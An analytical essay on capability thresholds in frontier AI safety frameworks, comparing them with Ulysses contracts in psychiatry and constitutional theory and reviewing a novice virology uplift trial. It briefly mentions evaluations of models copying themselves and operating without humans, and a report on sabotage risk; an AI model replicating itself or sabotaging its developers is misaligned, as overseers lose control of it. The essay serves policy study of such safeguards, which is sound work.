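# The costs of fixing AI safety thresholds before the risks are understood

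## What an AI safety threshold commits a company to

An AI safety threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which its developer promises to act. The ability might be guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon, automating attacks on computer networks, or carrying out AI research without human help. Companies set out these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that describe how they will test their models for severe risks and how they will respond to the results. The promised response is usually stronger protection, such as tighter security around the model or better blocking of harmful requests. Under the strictest commitments, the company also stops developing or releasing models until that protection is ready.

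Companies usually write thresholds for abilities that their current models lack, so they are choosing how to respond to a danger that nobody has yet observed. AI policy researchers disagree about how firmly a company should hold itself to that choice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It remains the clearest example of what a threshold contains.

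### The four parts of a threshold

A complete threshold names a capability, a test that detects it, the safeguards it makes necessary, and a consequence if those safeguards are missing. Anthropic (2023) organized these parts into ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Its policy covered only catastrophes, meaning harm that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2.

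| Level | Dangerous capability | Needed to store the model | Needed to let anyone use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | None of note, as with a chess program or a 2018 language model | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs, such as weapons information too unreliable to be useful | Security against opportunistic thieves; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, automated detection of misuse |
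| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication | Security that would probably stop non-state attackers and make theft expensive for states | Failed attempts by leading experts to extract dangerous help; closer monitoring |
| ASL-4 and above | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |

A model reached ASL-3 if it could substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe compared with what search engines and textbooks already made possible, or if it showed early signs of copying itself and operating without human help. Anthropic assessed a model's underlying ability and ignored any training to refuse harmful requests, because someone who stole the model could remove that training cheaply. It also counted abilities that further work could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost.

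A company has to test early and often enough to detect a dangerous capability in time. Models grow in large steps and testing is slow, so a model can pass the threshold between tests. Anthropic dealt with this by setting a warning level below the dangerous level. It measured growth in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. It promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months, and it aimed for a sixfold gap between the two levels. A model just under the warning level at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still fall short of the dangerous level.

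Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold included a numerical test for self-replication. The company listed five sample tasks, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours, and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries. Passing half the tasks would trigger the response. The weapons part of the threshold was described only in words, because the company was still working out with biosecurity experts which abilities mattered and how to measure them.

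The weapons half is hard for any company to measure because nobody can run the most direct experiment, which would be to give novices an AI model and see whether they could build and release a weapon. Testers instead set easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails these tasks is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly, or overrate it because it has memorized similar questions.

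Anthropic divided its safeguards into containment and deployment measures because a model can do harm even if it is never sold. Containment measures protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, from theft, and the company promised to have them ready before it trained an ASL-3 model. Deployment measures govern use, including use by the company's own staff. The hardest of these was red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model misbehave. The company expected this to take many dozens of hours per topic, and it promised not to deploy the model if the experts got help that would significantly enable a catastrophe.

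Anthropic pledged to pause training of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to protect them. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, the company called this pledge perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, staff would halt training and investigate whether the test was too sensitive. If it was, they would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the danger was real, training would stay on hold until the safeguards existed. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them. Anthropic itself would decide whether an alarm was false, so the procedure still left it a good deal of judgment.

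Other early frameworks covered the four parts unevenly. OpenAI committed not to release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and to stop developing one whose risk remained above "high". Google DeepMind named its dangerous levels and listed possible protections, but the first version of its framework left the company to decide case by case which protection went with which level.

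Anthropic's pledge to pause also covered safety levels that it had not yet defined. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before training any ASL-4 model, and so on. Unlike biosafety levels, which rank organisms that already exist, the upper ASLs referred to systems that nobody had built, and the company likened the work to "building the airplane while flying it". Its guess at ASL-4 included models able to survive and replicate in the real world, but it warned that the final version would probably look very different. Looking back, Anthropic (2026) described the later levels as "largely undefined".

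### Where the idea came from

Anthropic credited the underlying design to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a nonprofit, now called METR, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published a week after Anthropic's policy, asked developers to specify limits, protections, evaluations and responses, which correspond closely to the four parts above. It also asked for accountability, meaning ways for outsiders to verify that a company was keeping its word. METR presented these policies as a first step that cautious companies could take on their own and expected voluntary promises to be insufficient without regulation.

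Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, gave it a general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. An if-then commitment is a company's promise that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that the company will delay the model if they are not. Karnofsky called the capability a tripwire and gave a precise example. It involves an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no special expertise. The tripwire is the ability to give this person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction.

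OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish thresholds, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed that in the extreme case they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) records that eight of the twenty signatories had not.

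METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting release in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, which makes them hard to compare. Legislators have begun to build on the frameworks. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish one, comply with it and explain the thresholds they use. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, which commits them to setting a threshold ahead of the evidence.

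### Why draw the line early

The most obvious reason to commit to a threshold in advance is money. By the time a company finishes training a powerful model, it has spent heavily on it, and rivals may be about to release their own. It is easier to decide to hold the model back before anyone knows what that will cost. For this reason, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. People often compare such commitments to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens.

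An early threshold also gives staff a safeguard to build and a deadline. Some safeguards take years to develop. Anthropic thought ASL-4 security would need new research and several years of planning. If a company cannot train or sell its next model without a safeguard, the people who want the model have a reason to help finish the safeguard. Anthropic calls this an "internal forcing function" and says it worked at ASL-3, where the need to comply led it to develop better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky reports a similar effect on hiring, with several of Anthropic's safety and security teams growing quickly to have a reasonable chance of being ready. This evidence comes from the company and an advocate of the method, but it concerns specific work.

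METR wanted a published policy to reliably signal how a developer would behave when its models became dangerous. In *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, Zach Stein-Perlman likewise valued commitments because they help people outside a company predict what it will do. Another advantage of a conditional commitment is that people who expect danger soon and people who expect none for decades can both agree to it, since the second group doesn't expect the condition to be met any time soon.

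Outsiders can check a company's promise more easily when it is exact. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for a reader to tell whether the company had kept them. Secrecy also makes checking harder. In a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic said it kept a list of the specific weapons-related abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards, but treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with bodies such as government AI safety institutes. There are good reasons not to publish such a list, but without it the public can't tell whether Anthropic should have announced new safeguards sooner.

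### Escape clauses and revisions

The first policy contained an exception. Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" "in a situation of extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI itself would help in the defense. The company would consult governments first and present its case publicly as far as it could.

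METR had suggested a broader exception, so that careful developers would not slow down while careless ones raced ahead. A company could continue development if it judged the risks from other developers unacceptable and had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

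By May 2025 Anthropic's exception had moved closer to this. The company might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the total danger would then be small, and it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In the first version, Anthropic had taken the opposite approach to a related question, refusing to count other companies' language models in the background risk against which it judged its own. It argued that a rival's dangerous model did not make a dangerous Claude acceptable.

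The escape clause mattered less than Anthropic's ordinary power to amend the policy. The company called the policy its "current best guess" and said it would almost certainly need course corrections. Changes required board approval after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, and Anthropic had to publish them before they took effect. Anthropic had therefore promised to follow whatever version was in force and to change it openly, but not to keep any particular threshold. In February 2026 it used this power to drop its pledge to pause unilaterally.

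### The dispute

Critics of early thresholds argue that companies must guess which abilities will be dangerous, how to detect them and what protection will be enough, all before the evidence exists. They expect many of these guesses to be wrong. A company with a badly chosen threshold can keep it and pay for precautions that add little safety, or publicly drop it and give people less reason to believe its next promise. Anthropic reports that its thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, and that the safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for a single company to achieve. Karnofsky had warned in 2024 that much of the early work could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Critics of early thresholds therefore favor publishing ambitious goals and regular risk assessments, and making decisions based on the evidence available at the time.

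Defenders of fixed thresholds reply that a company is least able to judge fairly when the decision comes. It has a model ready to sell, runs most of the tests and writes the policy that interprets them, so it can easily persuade itself that the old threshold was a mistake. Even an imperfect threshold obliges the company to explain publicly why it is crossing it. Defenders can cite the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card from an advocacy group that has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's outside reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, and described the changes as "moving the goalposts".

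## The Ulysses contract and its critics

A Ulysses contract is an arrangement by which someone binds their later self because they expect to choose badly then. Almost everyone agrees that Ulysses was right to have himself tied to the mast, so comparing a safety threshold to his ropes makes the threshold sound obviously sensible. Philosophers, lawyers and psychiatrists have spent about half a century asking when other people are right to bind themselves this way. Most of their examples concern mental illness and national constitutions, but many of their objections also apply to a company that commits now to how it will treat a model it hasn't built yet.

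### What makes the story work

In Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and live, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. He orders them to ignore his pleas until the ship has passed the Sirens.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay on self-binding, the international relations scholar Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. Homer makes this easy. Circe has described the danger accurately, so Ulysses knows what the song will do to him before he hears it. The danger lasts only while the ship is within earshot, so he gives up little by being tied to the mast. The ropes hold, and he can't talk his way out of them because the crew can't hear him. The crew also know when to untie him because they can see that the island is behind them, so they don't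 have to judge his state of mind.

The political philosopher János Kis (2009) sets out the logic more formally in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. He describes a person who is calm and lucid now but expects temptation or fear to cloud their judgment later, a difference he calls a cognitive asymmetry. This person authorizes someone else to block what they will try to do in the later state. They stay in charge of their own life as long as the helper only carries out exact instructions, as Ulysses' crew do. If the crew had to decide for themselves when to untie the ropes, Ulysses would have handed them control of his life.

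### Why Elster changed his mind

The social theorist Jon Elster did much to turn the story into a theory. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he treated self-binding as a way for people with weak wills to achieve indirectly what a fully rational person would simply do. The binding had to set something in motion in the outside world, so a firm resolution did not count. A smoker who goes for a long walk in the mountains without cigarettes has made smoking impossible for the day. A smoker who tells his friends he is quitting can still smoke, but they will make sarcastic comments if he does.

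*Rational self-commitment* explains the trouble with bare resolutions by imagining a Ulysses whose friends may invite him into a bar. If he can easily decline when they ask, he gains nothing by deciding beforehand. If he will be tempted, his earlier decision is unlikely to be enough to explain how he stays out.

In 1979 Elster thought that groups might bind themselves too, and suggested that periodic elections were a way for voters to guard against their own impulsiveness. Many writers have said something similar about constitutions. Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) traces the analogy to the philosopher Spinoza, who cited the Persian kings' inability to repeal established laws. Elster went on to call his earlier claims contestable for two reasons. The people who write a constitution may mainly be binding others, including people not yet born. They may also fail to bind anyone, because a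 society has nothing outside itself to enforce the constraint. The closest equivalent is an international body such as the International Monetary Fund, and even that can only penalize broken promises.

Elster also saw a structural difference between a person and a society. A person has one part that plans for the long term and can restrain the impulsive parts. No group within a society has a comparable claim to represent the whole, because society has "neither an ego nor an id". He also raised a practical dilemma: a constitution that is nearly impossible to change may force a country into disaster when circumstances shift, but one that is easy to change may give way in the crisis it was written for.

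An AI company has one advantage over a society in that it could give an outside regulator, court or contractual partner the power to enforce its promise. Whether companies have done so becomes important below.

Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, separates strategic self-binding, which aims to influence what other people do, from self-binding that aims only at controlling oneself. Safety frameworks attempt both, since they were meant to restrain companies and also to reassure rivals and governments. The essay also discusses the traditional view that self-binding is a cold decision that prevents hot ones later. That view fits Ulysses, who gave his orders before he could hear the Sirens, better than it fits AI companies. Anthropic already had a model and competitors when it wrote its first thresholds. Its decision was cooler than it would have been with a finished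 model awaiting release, but was made under some of the same commercial pressure.

### Patients who bind themselves

The closest real cases are in psychiatry, because some severe illnesses come and go. A person with bipolar disorder may know from experience that during an episode they will refuse treatment they would want when well. In a self-binding directive, they instruct clinicians in advance to overrule that refusal.

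Futility Closet's *The Ulysses Contract* (2014) retells a case that the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, discussed in 1982. A patient known as J.S. agreed while well to join a trial of an experimental drug, but refused when he became ill. The research unit's lawyer decided that his earlier consent did not override the refusal, so the unit withdrew him. Once J.S. was back on his usual medication and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance.

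The case seems to favor binding, but the law also has to cover people who are less obviously ill when they change their minds. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that these contracts usually take effect while the patient is probably still legally competent. Doctors would be detaining or treating someone whose refusal the law would normally respect. Even *Ulysses Contracts* (2002), a dissertation that defends the practice, concedes that modern contracts differ from Homer's original in ways that need further justification.

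The law professor Rebecca Dresser was among the early critics. Her article *Ulysses and the Psychiatrists* (1982) examined the law and policy of contracts in which patients agree in advance to be committed to a hospital. Her later, more radical argument about advance directives in general was that if an illness changes someone deeply enough, the patient who must live with a directive may no longer be the person who wrote it, and one person can't consent on behalf of another. *Research Advance Directives* discusses this argument in connection with dementia and replies that a directive can carry moral authority even if its author and its subject are not strictly the same person.

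Companies have a milder version of this problem. The directors and staff who adopt a threshold may have left by the time a model reaches it, and their replacements may have joined for different reasons. Corporate law deals with much of this by treating the company as one continuing person, so a new chief executive can't disown debts the company took on under the old one. But a published policy doesn't bind successors in this way if the board can amend it.

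In *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, Harriet Standing and Rob Lawlor defend the contracts for patients who have relapsed before. They argue that competence comes in degrees, so a patient who refuses treatment may pass the usual legal test and still be less competent than when they signed. On this view, nobody has to show that the patient is now incapable of deciding, only that they were better able to decide earlier.

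Patients have mostly sided with the defenders. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzed a 2017 survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who took part, 719 (77%) thought self-binding was a good idea, 120 were neutral and 90 were opposed. The researchers also studied 565 written explanations. Of the 463 supporters who gave reasons, 411 said that illness distorts their thinking. Many described a clear shift they recognized from earlier episodes.

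The critics' reasons are the most useful part for judging AI thresholds. Of the 65 opponents who gave reasons, 33 had practical worries about how to write or apply a directive, including that it would go out of date. Twenty-six said their thinking while unwell could still be valid, and 26 objected on principle, often because overruling someone might violate their rights. A few preferred to rely on clinicians' judgment at the time. One wanted doctors to treat the symptoms in front of them, "not some guess made the previous year". Critics of early thresholds make a very similar argument about AI companies.

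The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.61% of the mailing list completed it, including carers, and the question began with the statement that some people thought self-binding was a good idea. Still, about a third of those who gave written reasons had been detained under mental health law, so many knew what they were agreeing to. An earlier analysis of the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services. The link with trust makes sense, since those services would enforce the commitment.

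### Waldron on disagreement

Legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) and his book *Law and Disagreement* make the most direct case against extending the Ulysses story to groups. Defenders of constitutional rights often say that a nation in a calm period binds itself against later panics. Waldron replied that most political change comes instead from good-faith disagreement about justice, with different views winning a majority at different times. In his view, a majority that entrenches its position is overriding later majorities that disagree, rather than protecting them from weakness of will.

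As Kis reconstructs the argument, there is no reason to treat the constitution-makers' opinion as the community's true voice and a later majority's opinion as a lapse. Waldron accepted that groups can briefly act irrationally, but he thought a rule delaying decisions would deal with that without permanently removing any option.

His other objection concerns whoever enforces the bond. Ulysses gave his crew an exact order, but a constitution gives judges abstract principles that they must apply using their own judgment, so the people they restrain end up under someone else's control. Waldron made a similar point with a drinker who gives a friend his car keys. The arrangement depends on the friend's judgment about when to return them. A friend with no discretion would have to keep the keys even if the drinker's child fell ill and nobody else at the party was fit to drive.

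Kis accepts that citizens are unlike Ulysses but argues that they may still have good reason to bind themselves, even if they are perfectly rational and will remain so. They need only believe that one way of making decisions is more likely than another to reach correct answers. Kis calls this difference an epistemic asymmetry between procedures. Voters can accept a legislature or a court on these grounds without thinking that their future selves will be mad.

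Waldron's argument applies only partly to companies. A board has no democratic electorate whose self-government it might violate, and companies already bind future directors when they sign long leases. But his point about good-faith disagreement still applies, because later directors who conclude that a threshold was in the wrong place may have a different, and possibly better, view of the evidence.

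### Four tests

These arguments reduce to four questions about any attempt to bind a later self. The answers are all clear in Homer's story, which makes it an appealing but potentially misleading model.

| Test | Ulysses | Patient with a directive | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the earlier chooser better informed? | Yes, Circe had told him what to expect | Often, from earlier episodes | Not clearly; successors may know more |
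| Can the trigger be specified? | Yes, by the ship's position | Fairly well, though clinicians must judge when capacity is lost | Only in broad principles |
| Who may release the bound party? | A crew who can't hear him | Clinicians who must interpret the directive | Judges, or a majority large enough to amend it |
| Is the later change of mind distortion or learning? | Distortion | Most patients surveyed say distortion; some disagree | Often honest disagreement |

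An AI company passes part of the test about information. It can foresee the commercial temptation to release a model, as Anthropic did when it promised to keep enough money for a pause. The company can judge this temptation better when it makes the commitment than it can later, because it can think about the pressure before it feels the full force of it.

A company that sets a threshold early knows much less about the danger than Ulysses did. Circe told him what the song would do and where he would hear it. Patients who write directives have often been through several episodes of their illness, but no company has experienced an AI catastrophe. A company setting an early threshold can therefore predict its own motives well, but it can't predict well the facts on which it will have to decide. The case for binding is strong where a decision depends mainly on resisting temptation, and weak where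 it depends on knowing which abilities are dangerous.

Specifying the trigger is difficult for the same reason. Even a numerical test, like Anthropic's for self-replication, can measure the wrong thing, and nobody could be sure that a model passing it would be dangerous. A threshold described only in words, like the company's first one for weapons, leaves much more room for argument. Models can also fall into a grey zone, where a developer can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high, whereas Ulysses's crew could tell when they had passed the Sirens' island.

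Ulysses was also tied up for only one short passage, whereas Anthropic's original pledge set no end date for a pause, which could have lasted for the years that ASL-4 safeguards might take to develop. A short restriction can be worth accepting even if it rests on a mistake, but an open-ended one needs better evidence because the harm from a mistake keeps growing.

The comparison with Ulysses is weakest on who may release the company, because Anthropic could release itself by amending its policy. By Elster's 1979 standard, this looks much more like the smoker's announcement to his friends than the walk in the mountains. Announcements do have some force, and Anthropic drew public criticism when it dropped its pledge to pause, but it had always been able to drop it. The penalty for doing so depends on how much outsiders still expect the company to keep its word, and that expectation can fall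 after a lapse.

Having an outside body enforce the threshold would help, though Waldron's example of the friend with the car keys shows the difficulty. An outsider could enforce an exact trigger almost mechanically. But many triggers are vague, so the outsider would have to study the model, weigh conflicting test results and decide whether an alarm was false. It would need much of the company's technical knowledge, and it would be using its own discretion. That may still be a good arrangement if the outsider has less money at stake. The justification would then be the one Kis gives, that a judge with less at stake is more likely to be right.

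The last test is the hardest to apply, because a company can change its mind partly because it has learned something and partly because its judgment is distorted. Suppose a model passes a biology test that was meant to trigger stronger safeguards, and staff conclude that the test was too easy. They may be right, but they may also have looked harder for flaws than they would have if the model had failed. An outsider reading the published explanation might be unable to tell how much of the conclusion came from learning and how much from distortion.

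Psychiatrists can at least check their decision with the patient afterwards. Once J.S. had recovered, he could say that he had wanted the treatment. A company's directors never get a similar chance to look back calmly, because there is always another model to release and the commercial pressure doesn't lift. The absence of a disaster doesn't prove the revision right either, since a company can take a bad risk and be lucky.

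Standing and Lawlor's argument about degrees of competence only partly applies to companies. Directors may have judged more fairly in the past even if they are still rational, just as a patient may have even if still competent. But a patient's earlier self is usually the better judge and has lost little by deciding early. A company's earlier self was less tempted but also less informed, so neither its earlier nor its later judgment is more trustworthy overall.

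This suggests that a company should bind itself most firmly on matters where its earlier self had the advantage. It can decide in advance who will review a disputed test, how long it must wait before loosening a threshold, and what it must publish when it does. Waldron's preference for delay over permanent restriction fits this approach. A waiting period gives outsiders time to object and lets a launch deadline pass, without requiring the company to know years ahead which result will matter. The Ulysses story gives much less reason to set in advance the level of capability that should trigger a pause.

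## How a threshold set early ends up in the wrong place

A company that fixes a capability threshold before it understands the risk has to guess which test will reveal the danger, whether the evidence will be conclusive, which safeguards it will be able to build, and which measurements will still be informative once the model exists. Any one of these guesses can be wrong even if the others are right. A company can replace a poor test within months, but it may have no way to build a missing safeguard.

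### Tests that miss the danger

The best-documented case is in biology. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model crosses the company's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it can "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in acquiring, making or using them. Developers used question sets in place of a direct test, and the results could reassure them only while models did worse than experts. By early 2025 the best models had caught up with the experts. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026).

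In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The results were not enough to argue that the risk was high, either. Experts write the test questions in technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer, and some laboratory skills are hard to learn from text.

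In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) replaced the questions with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist rebuilds a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease.

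Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

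| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Ratio of success rates | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059, just short of significance |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the models made no difference. On the main outcome, the interval runs from a three-quarters drop in success to more than a doubling, so the trial couldn't rule out that the models hindered participants or that they helped a lot. Hong and colleagues calculated the figure for a typical task after the trial, to get more information out of the few successes. That figure implies an 85.5% probability that the models help at least somewhat. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22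 intermediate steps tracked.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* collected predictions of the results from 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Hong and colleagues give these forecasts as 12% and 27%, which were also far too high. At the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard calculation suggests that reliably detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6% rate would take around 300 people in each group, four times as many as took part.

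Computer-based tests suggest that AI models help novices more than the laboratory trial indicated. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of biosecurity tasks. A company that relied on only one of these studies would conclude that its models gave amateurs either a great deal of help or very little, depending on which it chose.

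The trial's records cast doubt on the idea that the gap exists because hand skills will always hold novices back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Of the 60 people in the AI group who got as far as requesting materials for assembling DNA, 27 ended up working with the wrong pieces and four more chose the wrong method, often after bad advice from the models. Of the 29 who had a workable plan, 12 succeeded. Those 29 may have been more able, so this doesn't prove that the others would have done as well with better advice. Still, models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they cope better with badly worded questions.

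The result was therefore out of date almost immediately. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants could use one of them, GPT-5, for only the last dozen sessions, and another, Claude Opus 4.1, for only the final week. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. METR's author notes that a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The author proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year, rather than for every model, to check whether the quick tests can still be trusted.

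Even a larger and faster trial wouldn't show whether a model had crossed Anthropic's threshold, because "significantly assist" isn't defined by a number. Karnofsky's tripwire is numerical, a 10% chance that an amateur produces and releases a weapon, but the trial can't measure that either. Participants had easier work than an attacker would because they started with an equipped laboratory and simplified, separate tasks. But they had only 156 hours, while Karnofsky's imagined attacker has six months. A company would have to estimate the net effect of these differences, and that estimate would probably matter more than the trial result.

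### Two lines instead of one

A company has two points to worry about: where it can no longer make a good case that a model's risk is low, and where it can convince outsiders that the risk is high. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, calls the range between them the grey zone and argues that a company may spend a long time in it. A threshold, by contrast, implies a single point at which a model goes from acceptable to dangerous.

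The laboratory trial shows how the zone arises. Suppose a company had decided beforehand that a model was dangerous if it doubled a novice's chance of success on a typical task. The company could show that its model was safe only if the whole plausible range of effects lay below 2, and that it was dangerous only if the whole range lay above 2. Hong and colleagues' range for a typical task runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the company could show neither. A more precise study could narrow the range, but new models keep arriving and each one shifts it.

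Anthropic has been in this position since at least May 2025, when it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards and could no longer show that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, with the laboratory trial complete, it still called the evidence ambiguous. It has had similar trouble with its thresholds for automated AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and relied on more subjective judgment than it would like. It decided to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

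In the first safety frameworks, crossing a threshold was meant to do two things at once: oblige the company to protect its own models, and give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act. METR's suggested exception for careful developers relied on the same idea, since a company using it would have to tell the authorities that its work was no longer safe. If the grey zone is wide, the company needs to protect its models well before it has evidence that would persuade others. If it pauses when it first loses the ability to prove safety, it has little to show anyone else, so its rivals may carry on and officials may decide that it raised a false alarm. If it waits until it can convince them, it may by then have been selling a dangerous model for a year.

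One reply is that the company should bear the burden of proof. A drug manufacturer has to show that a medicine is safe enough before regulators approve it, and if the evidence is unclear, the drug stays off the market. Anthropic moved some way towards this in October 2024, when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. In its latest recommendations for the whole industry, it also asks developers to argue for safety.

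That reply works well for choosing where the line should go, but it leaves open who will enforce it. A drug regulator holds every manufacturer to the same standard, so a cautious manufacturer doesn't lose its market to a careless one. An AI company that adopts the standard alone has no such protection. The grey zone is therefore a stronger argument against a unilateral pause than against a duty to add safeguards, which a company can add without persuading anyone.

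### Safeguards that nobody can build

An if-then commitment also fixes the required safeguard in advance. If a company chooses that safeguard by asking what would make the risk low, it may pick one that turns out to be impossible. Its promise to add the safeguard or delay then becomes a promise to stop for an unknown length of time.

Security for model weights is the main example. RAND, an American research institute, has defined a scale of security levels for AI developers. The top level, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable and best-resourced state cyber agencies. RAND's researchers judged SL5 "currently not possible" and said reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic cited their judgment in February 2026 when explaining why it was giving up its unilateral commitments at higher levels.

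Anthropic had never formally adopted SL5 as its requirement, but used it to illustrate how hard the higher levels could become. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) recommends roughly SL4, one level lower, for models that automate AI research. The company says that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not subject to a credible safety regime of their own. If the governments with the best hackers agreed to such a regime, a developer would need less security. A company writing a threshold in 2023 couldn't know which attackers it would have to stop, so it couldn't know how much security it was promising to build.

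Anthropic considered defining its higher levels to be easy to meet, but rejected the idea because it would defeat the purpose of the policy. Instead, it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It now includes SL4 in the industry recommendations and makes more modest promises of its own, such as research projects on unprecedented levels of security.

Defenders of fixed thresholds can answer that if nobody can protect a model from theft by a hostile state, and theft could lead to catastrophe, then stopping is the right response and the threshold has worked. On this view, an impossible requirement is a sign that the risk is out of control, not a drafting error. This is persuasive if the danger is as great as was assumed when the threshold was set, but it makes the whole decision depend on that assumption. A company that has overestimated the danger can still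 continue its work if it can afford the safeguard, but if the safeguard is impossible, the same overestimate halts its work indefinitely.

A required safeguard can also be too strict on a small point. In mid-May 2025, shortly before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, such as technically skilled employees. The previous version had excluded insiders only if they were highly sophisticated and working for a state. Anthropic argued that biological misuse would probably come from large numbers of people bypassing a model's filters, and that the few employees able to steal the weights hardly affected the risk. The argument is plausible, and it helped Anthropic bring the standard into force later that month. An outsider can't tell from the amendment alone whether the original requirement was too strict or Anthropic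 relaxed it to one it could meet.

### Measures that go stale

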